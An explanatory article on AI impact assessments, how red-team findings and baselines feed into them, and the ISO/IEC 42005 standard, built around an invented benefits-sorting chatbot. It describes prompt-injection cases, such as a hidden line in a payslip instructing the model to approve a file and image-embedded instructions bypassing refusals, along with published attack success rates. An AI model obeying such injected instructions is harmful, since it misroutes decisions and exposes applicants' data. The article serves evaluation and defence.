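# Impact assessments for AI systems: what they must cover and how they use red-team findings

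## What impact assessments, red-team reports and baselines are

An AI impact assessment is a document in which an organisation analyses how the use of an AI system may affect people, groups or society, and sets out what it will do in response. The organisation writes it before the system goes into use and revises it afterwards. Much of the evidence comes from red-team reports, which record what happened when testers deliberately tried to make the system fail or do harm, and from baseline measurements, which give the organisation figures to compare its results with.

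A city might buy an AI model to sort housing benefit applications into three queues: ready for payment, missing documents, and further investigation. The city's impact assessment would name the people affected, including applicants, their children, and the caseworkers whose jobs change. It would also describe how the system could hurt them. For example, a family wrongly placed in the investigation queue may wait weeks for money the city owes it, and this may happen more often to applicants who write in a second language. The assessment would set out countermeasures, such as requiring a caseworker to read each file before the city refuses an applicant, and name the official responsible for them.

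The red-team report would be narrower. Testers might hide a line of text in a scanned payslip telling the model to mark the file ready for payment, or try to make the model reveal another applicant's income. The report would give the number of attempts and successes, and what the supplier changed as a result. For the baseline, the city could have experienced caseworkers sort several hundred old applications, then count how many they sent to the wrong queue. Suppose the model sends 6 percent to the wrong queue. That would be an improvement if the caseworkers' error rate is 9 percent, but three times as many errors if their rate is 2 percent.

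### Origins of the impact assessment

Impact assessments were used in other fields before they were applied to AI. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the human environment and to report the results in an environmental impact statement. Companies later applied a similar method to human rights, for example at a mine in Eritrea. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, writes that the FRIA, the EU's newest version, builds on experience with two earlier kinds, human rights assessment and privacy assessment. The best-known privacy assessment is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires for risky processing of personal data.

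Proposals aimed specifically at algorithms followed. In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst suggested "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing. Early the next year, the AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) urged a New York City task force on automated decision systems to adopt a similar framework. The full proposal came in April, when Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, set out five elements for public agencies:

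- a self-assessment of existing and proposed systems;
- review by outside researchers;
- notice to the public before the agency acquires a system;
- a period for public comment;
- a way for affected people to challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use.

This was more open than the DPIA. A DPIA binds private companies as well as public bodies, but Reisman and colleagues pointed out that the public does not get to see it and that it has no built-in role for outside researchers. They wrote that environmental impact assessments had not solved environmental degradation, though observers credited them with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and with informing the public. That is evidence about how agencies behave, and only indirectly about how much harm they prevent. Canada soon put the idea into practice for its own agencies, in a version that *Governing Algorithmic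 Systems with Impact Assessments* describes as checklist-style.

Private companies have since adopted the practice. Berrick (2024) consulted more than 60 of them for *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* and found that they typically take four steps: they start an assessment, gather information about the model and system, weigh risks against benefits, and then choose and test measures to manage the risks. A document's title doesn't reliably indicate its contents, because terminology varies. Some governments use "AI risk assessment" and "AI impact assessment" interchangeably, while others distinguish them. According to Mantelero, EU digital legislation does not.

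### Audits, risk registers and system cards

Organisations produce several other documents that overlap with an impact assessment. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions* defines an AI audit as an internal or external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a normative framework. An auditor therefore starts from an existing list of requirements, whereas impact assessors have to work out for themselves whom the system could harm. An auditor may later check whether they did so properly.

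A risk register is a running list of an organisation's risks, usually with an owner and a status for each. It often includes risks to the organisation itself, such as lawsuits or lost revenue. In the benefits example, the supplier's possible bankruptcy belongs in the city's risk register. The impact assessment covers it only to the extent that applicants would go unpaid.

A system card is a provider's description of a model or system, its test results and its limitations. OpenAI published one for its GPT-4o model, but in 2024 Berrick still described giving such cards to customers as a nascent practice. A card for a general-purpose model has to serve thousands of different customers. The provider can report that the model makes more mistakes in some languages than in others, but cannot know which languages the city's applicants speak.

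### Red-teaming and benchmark testing

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. It began in the military as a way to find flaws in a plan, and computer security teams adopted it to find weaknesses in technical systems. For generative AI, it mostly means giving a model prompts designed to draw out harmful content. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's communications regulator, describes four stages: assembling a team and setting objectives, attacking the model, analysing the outputs, and acting on the findings.

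In a benchmark test, evaluators give every model the same predetermined prompts, which lets them compare the models. One safety benchmark that Ofcom describes, from the industry and research group ML Commons, contained more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Red-teamers give up comparability so that they can adapt their prompts as they go. If misspelled words get past a filter, for example, they can try more misspellings.

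People use the term "red-teaming" loosely. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses it to cover adversarial testing, jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) and related approaches. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2023, more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models in what the organisers called a red-teaming challenge, with 21 tasks fixed in advance, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that some participants thought this did not meet the definition of red-teaming, because a fixed list rules out finding failures that nobody has thought of. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), an account of the next year's event by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, reported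 some added clarity but continuing questions about how to carry out the practice. In April 2025, the standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project for a technical specification on red-teaming, including its terminology.

Red-teaming works best on failures that everyone can recognise, such as the benefits model revealing another applicant's income. It is harder to show with individual attacks whether the model sorts applications fairly, and the city would do better to compare error rates between groups of applicants. For this reason, Friedler and colleagues recommend using red-teaming alongside impact assessments, external audits and public consultation. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks*, a workshop report by Hicks, Guest and colleagues (2023), similarly concludes that any legal mandate should concern risk management as a whole rather than centre on a single method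 such as red-teaming.

### What a usable red-team report records

Security red teams agree the goals, threat model, rules and reporting requirements with the host organisation before they begin. AI red-teaming has not yet shown the same commitment, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), and reports vary accordingly. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) offers a bank of questions for planning and documenting an exercise. For the authors of an impact assessment, a usable report needs at least the following:

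- the version of the system, and which safeguards were active;
- the access testers had, from a public chat window to the model's inner workings;
- who the testers were and what instructions they received;
- the threat considered, meaning who might attack, with what aim and what resources;
- the number of attempts, and the number of tries allowed for each;
- the results, and the rule for deciding what counted as a failure;
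- the fixes, and whether testers repeated the attack afterwards;
- what the team left untested.

Each item can change how a reader should interpret the result. A model may look harmless because a filter blocked the testers' questions, so the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) requires developers to state which safeguards were active in each evaluation and whether testers tried to get past them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies suggesting that tests miss risks when testers have access only to a model's outputs, and warns that evaluators may allow fewer attempts or weaker tools than real users will have.

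Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed along 13 dimensions, including length, the expertise required of testers and whether the text defined the harm in question. They then ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models, changing only the instructions while keeping the attacking model and method constant. Success rates were higher when the instructions contained examples and lower when they explicitly defined harm. Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret red-teaming results without knowing the instructions. This holds for success rates, but it is perhaps too strong for a single reproducible failure, which is informative however the testers found it.

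The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the intended failure. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of these rates often lack a sound basis, because teams choose different attacks, allow different conditions and use different judges, human or automated, to decide what counts as success. The number of tries alone can change the rate. An attack that works one time in twenty will work at least once in twenty independent tries about 64 percent of the time, so two teams could correctly report 5 percent and 64 percent for the same attack on the same model.

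Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 520 harmless answers in a row do little to distinguish a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts from one that fails once in 2,000. When failures are more common, the same number of harmless answers in a row can be strong evidence. A report of "no failures" therefore needs to include the number of attempts.

Experts told Ofcom that firms can find it difficult to add safeguards after a red-team exercise, and that some skip this step because they are eager to release a product. If a red-team report only lists failures, the people writing the impact assessment cannot state the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

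### The four baselines

"Compared with what?" has at least four common answers, and they can lead to different verdicts on the same system.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The situation without the AI | How much harm does the system add to, or remove from, what would happen anyway? |
| Human decision-makers | Does the system do this task better or worse than the people who do it now? |
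| The previous version | Did the latest change make the system safer or more dangerous? |
| A person without the model | How much more can someone do with the model than with other available tools? |

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines baseline risk as the risk without language models, estimates it from historical frequencies, past cases and expert opinion, and calls any risk the models add "marginal risk". For the city, this baseline covers the whole benefits service as it runs today, including the backlog. A model that sorts slightly worse than a caseworker might still leave applicants better off if it cuts the wait from ten weeks to two.

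Comparing the system with human decision-makers isolates performance on the task itself. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of evaluating tenders, where there is often no agreed right answer to check a decision against. The comparison was between a human working with an AI and two humans, on 200 synthetic cases. The rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2 percent lower with the AI. A gap that small supports little more than the claim that the AI did no worse. Consistency is also an imperfect substitute for accuracy, since two evaluators can agree and both be wrong.

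The previous version is often the most convenient baseline because the provider already has the figures. But it can also mislead, because if each release is only a little riskier than the last, every release passes while the total risk keeps growing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparison with other available models is useful but warns against relying on it alone.

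Researchers use the baseline of a person without the model mainly to study misuse. In an "uplift" study, they measure how much better people perform a dangerous task, such as planning a cyberattack, with a model's help. They typically compare that help with what people can find through an internet search. The city would rarely need such a study, but the company that built the underlying language model might.

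### Providers and deployers

The company that supplies the benefits model is a provider, an organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. The city is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work. Some organisations are both. An impact assessment needs information from both roles. The provider usually holds the test results, such as how often the model followed hidden instructions, while the deployer knows the people affected, including how many applicants will miss the rent if a payment comes three weeks late.

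Getting them into one document is difficult. Many of the companies in Berrick's research struggled to get the information they needed from outside developers. Some developers withheld it for commercial reasons, and sometimes the salespeople or lawyers who took the questions lacked the expertise to answer them. Several companies reported that developers had become more forthcoming. More than two organisations are often involved, since the city's supplier may have built on another company's language model and never seen that company's full results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that because such organisations share limited information, it is hard to tell which risks are most likely or most serious.

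Deployers can run their own tests. Ofcom found that businesses building applications on someone else's model often red-team those applications regardless of what the model's developer has done, focusing on their own users and the harms most likely on their services. A public body also has some leverage before it signs a contract, and Reisman and colleagues wanted the assessment to take place then. They wanted it to cover donated systems too. The data analysis company Palantir had given its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made the system less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been.

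Standards, laws and companies divide this work between providers and deployers in different ways. Four questions, put to each case in turn, bring out the differences:

1. What must the assessment cover, and whose interests count?
2. What test evidence must it contain, and does that include red-teaming?
3. With which baseline must its authors compare the system?
4. What triggers an update? If the city's supplier replaces the underlying model in March, a red-team report from January describes a system that the city no longer uses.

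## How a red-team finding becomes part of an impact assessment

A red-team report lists failures. The authors of an impact assessment have to work out whom those failures could hurt, how badly and how often, and how much risk remains after a fix. They can do this in eight steps:

1. Finding: record the failure and the conditions under which it occurred.
2. Affected group: name the people who would meet it in real use.
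3. Severity: describe what it would cost them.
4. Likelihood: estimate how often it would happen.
5. Baseline: compare that estimate with the chosen baseline.
6. Safeguard: choose a measure to prevent the failure or limit the damage.
7. Retest: attack the system again with the safeguard in place.
8. Residual risk: state what remains, and who accepts it.

One invented example illustrates all eight. The city that sorts housing benefit applications with an AI model also runs a chatbot to answer applicants' questions. A tester posing as an applicant writes that she has just started a part-time job and asks when she must report it. The chatbot tells her to wait for her annual review, but the city's rules require her to report it within one month.

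### The people affected and the severity

Microsoft's AI red team divides each finding into the system, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness behind the failure, and the impact. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the actor need not be an attacker. In the city's case, the actor is an applicant with an everyday question. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful output is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone has worked to get past the safeguards.

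People whose income changes between reviews, such as parents who pick up shifts before Christmas, are the most exposed to this error. The assessors should also check which languages the testers used. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in the safety training. They did not determine whether this holds for languages with less training data. Refusing a dangerous request is also a different skill from explaining a benefits rule, so the city would need its own tests in the languages its applicants write.

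The severity of a finding depends on how the system is used. The same language model could help someone write fiction or summarise patient records, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, and a mistake in a patient summary could do far more damage. In the benefits case, a family that follows the chatbot's advice may receive too much money for ten months and then have to pay it back. The assessors would record the likely size of the debt, whether the city can waive it, and whether the family could have noticed the mistake in time.

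### Why one failure does not give a frequency

The tester's exchange proves that the chatbot can give this wrong answer. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming a type of "existence proof", in which testers produce examples of bad behaviour, sometimes of a kind nobody had anticipated, without trying to measure it. One example is enough reason for the city to investigate, but the city cannot tell from it whether to expect ten such answers a year or ten thousand.

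Bullwinkel and colleagues write that when a red team finds a prompt that draws out a harmful response, it may not know how often that prompt, or a similar one, would do so again, because models respond probabilistically. The team also has little insight into why the prompt worked, and people may disagree about whether the response was harmful. Flaws in conventional software are usually easier to reproduce and explain. For example, the Microsoft team found an outdated component in a video-processing product that let an attacker reach internal resources with a specially crafted file.

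Testers can repeat a prompt to find out how often the system fails on it. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the Microsoft team sent it each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. One of the prompts was about a secretary talking to a boss. This gives a failure rate for those prompts, but the rate in real use also depends on what people ask, and red-teamers often choose prompts they expect to cause failures.

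Red-team prompts sometimes don't test what they were meant to test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier study, which had reported that models complied with between 31 and 52 percent of them without any special attack. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they found one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly allowed. A high compliance rate on such a list is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

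### From a failure rate to a yearly estimate

Once testers have a failure rate, the assessors can turn it into an estimate of harm:

**yearly harms = uses × share of uses of the tested kind × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm**

The first two figures come from the deployer's records, and the third from testing. The fourth is often the hardest to find, but the city might estimate it by following up with a sample of people who received wrong advice.

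The figures in this example are invented. The chatbot has 500,000 conversations a year, and 4 percent of them, or 20,000, concern changes in income. Testers ask 300 questions about such changes and get wrong advice 6 times, a failure rate of 2 percent. They then give the same questions to the clerks who answer the city's phones, and the clerks get 1.5 percent wrong. After the supplier fixes the chatbot, the testers make another 300 attempts and find no wrong answers.

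| Who answers | Failure rate | Wrong answers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot before the fix | 2% (95% interval about 0.7% to 4.3%) | 400 (about 140 to 860) |
| Chatbot after the fix | 0 of 300 (upper bound about 1%) | at most about 200 |
| Clerks | 1.5% | 300 |

The 95 percent interval is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with 6 failures in 300 attempts. It includes the clerks' 1.5 percent, so the first test does not establish that the chatbot was worse than the clerks, even though the chatbot's figure of 400 is higher than the clerks' 300.

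The upper bound for the second test comes from the "rule of three". If a test produces no failures in *n* independent attempts, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A system with failure rate *p* has probability (1 − *p*)^*n* of completing *n* attempts without a failure. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which is 1 percent for 300 attempts. The true number of wrong answers could be far below 200, but the test cannot show that.

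These figures count wrong answers, but the formula estimates harms. If one wrong answer in ten leaves a family in debt, the estimates become 40 families a year before the fix, at most 20 after it, and 30 with the clerks. The fourth factor may also differ between the chatbot and the clerks, because a clerk might hear hesitation on the phone and check the rule. If the chatbot's mistakes are twice as likely as the clerks' to end in debt, the upper bound after the fix rises to 40 families, and the city can no longer conclude that the chatbot does less harm than the clerks.

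The result depends most on the assumption that the testers' prompts resemble ordinary use. The testers may have written complete, tidy questions, while applicants leave out the date they started work or ask about three things at once. If the repaired chatbot gets 3 percent of real questions wrong, it will give 600 wrong answers a year, twice as many as the clerks. If the testers instead picked unusually difficult cases, the result could overstate the number of wrong answers. The city could reduce this mismatch by drawing its test questions at random from past conversations, with names removed.

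Several other assumptions could overturn the comparison:

- The 300 attempts have to be reasonably independent. Thirty questions asked ten times each cover much less ground than 300 different ones.
- The clerks' rate needs a decent sample too. If it comes from 3 errors in 200 questions, its own 95 percent interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.3 percent.
- The chatbot may attract more questions because it is open at night. At 30,000 questions a year, the upper bound after the fix is 300 wrong answers, the same as the clerks gave on 20,000.
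- The total may hide an uneven distribution. Clerks tend to make scattered mistakes, whereas a chatbot could give the same wrong answer to everyone with seasonal work.

The count also depends on the judge who marks the answers. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected measured rate as the true failure rate times the share of real failures that the judge catches, plus the share of good answers times the rate at which the judge wrongly flags them. In their illustration, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each. But the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

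False alarms matter even more when failures are rare. Suppose the city's judge catches 90 percent of wrong answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of correct ones. A true failure rate of 2 percent would appear as about 2.8 percent, or roughly 560 wrong answers a year instead of 400. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that language models work well as judges on simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. For questions about benefits law, the city would want an experienced caseworker to mark the answers.

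Clerks are the baseline here because the chatbot would take over some of their work. Amsterdam likewise compared a welfare fraud model with its caseworkers, while the European code of practice for the most capable models uses reference models.

### Safeguards, retests and residual risk

A safeguard can reduce any part of the formula. The supplier might correct the chatbot's information about reporting deadlines, which lowers the failure rate. The city could send all questions about income to a clerk, which lowers the number of uses. It could also waive debts caused by the chatbot's bad advice, which makes a failure less likely to cause harm. In the video-processing case, the product's developers updated the faulty component and also cut it off from the network, so that another flaw there would do less damage.

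At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks and product teams develop the fixes, so an assessor has to collect information from both. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red-teaming is done only for show unless organisations track each issue, rank it by risk, fix it, and verify that the fix has not caused new problems.

A fix can cause new problems. After the repair, the chatbot might refuse to discuss income at all and send everyone to a phone line with a 40-minute wait. A retest should therefore repeat the original questions, add new ones on the same subject, and include ordinary questions that the chatbot ought to answer. It should also try other ways of triggering the same failure. A retest using text alone would have missed the failure Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, in which a model usually refused to produce illegal content when testers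 asked in text but often complied when they placed the instructions on an image.

A clean retest can also be due to luck. If the chatbot's true failure rate was 0.7 percent, the low end of the first interval, and the fix did nothing, it would still pass 300 attempts without a failure about one time in eight. If the rate was 2 percent and the fix did nothing, the chance would be about one in 400. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair, which gives more evidence than a single retest, provided the testers keep changing their attacks.

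The retest also has to match the system in use. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's chat site than through the programming interface without a system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model). The chat site's system prompt included safety instructions. A city that uses the model through the programming interface cannot assume that the chat site's results apply to its system.

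In the invented case, the entry for residual risk might read: "At most about 200 wrong answers a year on changes in income, assuming that test questions resemble real ones; version 3.2, tested in English; accepted by the head of housing benefits." A later reader can check this entry against the chatbot's logs. If the logs contain 50,000 questions about income instead of 20,000, the city has to redo the estimate.

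### Rates over repeated tries

The calculation so far assumes that each person asks once. If the chance of failure is *p* on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At 2 percent per try, the chance over ten tries is about 18 percent.

The figure to use in the assessment depends on who is using the chatbot. An applicant may ask once and act on the answer, so the rate for a single try is a sensible starting point. A fraudster who hides instructions in a scanned payslip can keep changing the wording until something works, so the assessors need to estimate how many people would attempt this and how many tries each could make before the city noticed. Limiting the number of uploads per person could therefore help, even though it would not make the model harder to fool.

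In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, researchers reported an 89 percent success rate for a new attack against Meta's Llama 2 model, compared with 31 percent for an established one. They had generated 392 responses per prompt for the new attack and picked the most promising, but had generated only one per prompt for the old attack. An attack that works 1 percent of the time would have a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also ran each plain prompt from another study 50 times, at a setting that makes the model's output more random. Without any special attack, 83 percent of the prompts produced at least one response that counted as a success.

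Some developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt, compared with 57.1 percent with safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Quoting only one of these figures could make the model look either secure or highly vulnerable.

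These results also show the limits of the formula. For the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, the rates would be about 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for 100. This is probably because some combinations of attack and target work quickly and others hardly ever do, so extra attempts keep hitting the same resistant cases. Whenever they can, assessors should measure success over the number of attempts they care about, because a rate calculated from the single-attempt rate may be far too high.

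### NIST's ARIA pilot

A more direct way to find out how red-team results relate to ordinary use is to test the same system both ways. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried this in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA. When NIST launched it, NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024) acknowledged that red-teaming cannot directly reveal whether a failure occurs when people use a system normally. The pilot therefore put each application through three levels of testing:

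- in model testing, evaluators sent the application a short script of prompts to check that it worked as claimed;
- in red-teaming, people tried to break its guardrails;
- in field testing, people used it for an everyday task and then filled in a questionnaire.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application had to perform at least one of three harmless tasks that stood in for more serious risks. According to the *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), discussing a television series without giving away later episodes stood in for protecting dangerous information. Planning meals around allergies and diets represented the risk that a system serves some groups worse than others, and planning travel represented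 the risk of confident falsehoods.

An application could violate its guardrails by releasing forbidden information or by withholding information that the user was entitled to. In its instructions, NIST (2025) encouraged the red-teamers to try to cause both failures, for example by getting the television application to reveal an ending or to withhold information about an actor's other shows.

Trained annotators then read the conversations and answered set questions about them, including whether the application had broken a guardrail. NIST combined their answers with the testers' questionnaires in the Contextual Robustness Index, which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The pilot scored "validity and reliability", roughly whether an application did what its users needed and did so consistently. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how the answers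 are combined, mostly by averaging, into a score for each level of testing, the highest of which becomes the overall score. The paper reports results for three applications, based on 51 red-teamers, 19 field testers and 196 annotated sessions.

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B: television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
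| C: meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application got its worst score at a different level of testing. The travel planner looked almost faultless in scripted tests, and its problems appeared mainly when red-teamers tried to break it. The television application did worst with ordinary users, who found it unhelpful and incomplete. An organisation that had only red-teamed the television application would have reported a lower risk than users faced.

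The meal planner showed the opposite pattern, with annotators giving it 9.00 for basic functionality in model testing, close to the worst possible score, but only 1.88 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the model may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or that the script may not have reflected how people plan meals. They also warn that the high scores came from small samples. NIST's script for this task had only eight prompts, including one for a July 4th barbecue with a $50 budget.

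People also disagreed within a single level of testing. Field testers of the television application reported no spoilers, a score of 0.0 on that question, while annotators scored guardrail violations in field testing at 3.26. Part of the gap may exist because annotators also counted withheld information as a violation. Testers may also have missed some spoilers, since someone who has not seen a series cannot always recognise one. Benefits applicants likewise cannot always tell when a chatbot misstates a rule, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way for the city to count wrong answers.

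Expert annotation was also difficult. NIST reports that, across all 508 annotated dialogues, annotators answered "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times when asked about guardrail violations, and could not decide in another 111 cases. After calibration, there were 49 "yes" and 218 "no" answers. "Yes" answers made up 29 percent of definite answers in the first set and 18 percent in the second.

The scores cannot go directly into the formula for yearly harms because they combine several kinds of judgement, including whether the dialogue felt natural, and do not give a failure rate. NIST also warns against comparing the applications with each other, since they performed different tasks, and the scores do not yet account for measurement uncertainty. The pilot had 19 field testers, while NIST's original overview envisaged field tests with several thousand participants, some under control conditions.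 The pilot is therefore better evidence that the three methods can disagree than of how much they usually disagree.

### Criticisms of red-teaming as evidence

Majumdar and colleagues write that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red-teaming. Published results show this. VentureBeat compared what four developers had disclosed about prompt injection in spring 2026. Anthropic tested four kinds of use and gave attack success rates after different numbers of attempts. OpenAI tested one kind and gave a single score. Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta relied on a public set of 97 tasks. A city choosing between these suppliers could not use these results to rank them.

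Bullwinkel and colleagues regard standardisation as an open question. They offer their own way of breaking down a finding as a step towards standardisation, but warn that individual frameworks are often too restrictive. Their caution is reasonable for methods, because testers who all follow the same script will miss the same failures. It applies less to reporting, since teams that use different methods can still record the same basic facts.

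NIST has been working on common procedures. In August 2026, NIST (2026) opened a draft framework called TEVV-Athlon for public comment. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own risks and objectives. In September, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. Both are guides to designing a test, and assessors still need to check whether two published results are comparable.

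A second criticism, from Majumdar and colleagues, is that red-teamers concentrate on flaws in the model and overlook the wider system of users, organisations and other software. They propose red-teaming at every stage from a project's inception to its retirement, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all. The Microsoft team already attacks complete products. In one operation it combined hidden instructions with ordinary hacking techniques to extract private user data, an attack that a test of the model alone would not have uncovered. The broader red-teaming that Majumdar and colleagues propose has much in common with an impact assessment. It would help the city decide whether to have a chatbot, but would not produce a failure rate.

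Testers may also be the wrong people to notice certain harms. Majumdar and colleagues cite research suggesting that most employees who do this work have limited knowledge of law, ethics, or other languages and cultures, and that most testing is in English. One response is to involve the public. In NIST's 2024 overview, experts imitate malicious users and look for narrow harms, while members of the public could supply large amounts of data on diffuse ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues raise the possibility of open-source red-teaming by people from many backgrounds. The city could invite applicants and welfare advisers to spend a day testing the chatbot. They would probably ask questions that the supplier had not considered. The chatbot's failure rate that day would still not be its rate in ordinary use, because volunteers differ from other applicants and would know they were testing it.

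Disclosure is a harder problem, since the organisation with the most to lose from a bad result often decides whether to publish it. Results from government tests can also go unpublished. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise in October 2024, part of the ARIA programme, in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems. NIST did not publish the results, reportedly for political reasons. An organisation can have good reasons to withhold a working attack, but they seldom apply to the number of attempts, the success rate or whether a fix held. A deployer can ask for this information before signing a contract and record any refusal in its impact assessment.

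Red-teaming is weakest on effects that build up slowly. Applicants might come to trust the chatbot so much that they stop reading official letters, and clerks who rarely answer questions might forget the rules, which would also make the human baseline worse. Test prompts would not reveal either change. Schwartz and colleagues wrote in the ARIA plan that existing methods did not adequately cover systemic impacts or the ways people act on what an AI tells them. NIST responded with field testing, including a questionnaire that asked people how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip the application had recommended. Their answers record only what they intended on the day of the test. The plan left changes in users over longer periods to future evaluations, so for now a deployer has to look for them after launch, for instance by checking each year whether more families owe money because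 they reported income changes late.

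## The international standard ISO/IEC 42005

ISO/IEC 42005 is an international standard on how to assess the effects of AI systems on people and society. Its full title is *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*. ISO/IEC published the 39-page first edition on 28 May 2025. It is meant for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI.

Following ISO/IEC 42005 is voluntary. The draft's clauses on process use "should", ISO's term for a recommendation. A guide by the law firm CMS, *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, confirms that the standard does not require certification, although the guide often uses "must" for the same steps. By contrast, the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment and US federal agencies' assessments have compulsory contents. The UK edition, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025),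 published by the British standards body BSI, warns that compliance does not give immunity from legal obligations.

ISO sells the full text for 181 Swiss francs. Free previews contain the table of contents, the introduction and the first definitions. A final draft dated January 2025 is public as far as clause 5.6, though its wording may differ slightly from the published text. For everything after that clause, only headings and summaries such as CMS's are public.

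### Relation to ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and checks an organisation uses to run its AI work. Organisations can be certified against it. Two of its clauses cover impact assessment, 6.1.4 under planning and 8.4 under operation. According to Cyberday's *6.1.4*, a software vendor's paraphrase, an organisation must document the results of its impact assessments and use them in its AI risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42005 describes one way to carry out impact assessments, and its Annex A maps the two standards to each other. A supplier whose customers require 42001 certification therefore has a practical reason to use 42005.

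ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks, and Annex B of 42005 explains how that differs from assessing impacts. As with a risk register, the risk to the organisation can differ from the harm to people. Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI tool to rank job applicants. If rejected applicants never learn that a tool ranked them, few will sue, and the company could face little legal risk while causing a lot of harm. Under 42005, the organisation uses what it learns about the effects on people in its wider risk assessment.

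### Running the assessment

Clause 5 covers the assessment process. An organisation should document how it conducts assessments and how they connect with its other procedures, such as privacy reviews. It also decides when to assess. ISO recommends assessing throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring after launch, but the draft sets no fixed interval.

The draft allows triage, in which a shorter assessment determines whether a system needs a full one. If only "high-risk" systems get the full version, the organisation should document what counts as high risk. Triage saves work on systems such as spam filters and spelling checkers. However, the organisation defines high risk itself, so an employer could choose a definition that excludes its own ranking tool.

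An assessment can cover a whole system or one component, such as the part that reads CVs. Someone has to take responsibility for tasks such as finding resources, consulting interested parties and reporting the results. The draft mentions labour representatives as possible contributors. Under the draft, assessors should have suitable experience and access to information, but the clause on responsibilities does not require them to be independent of the team that built or bought the system.

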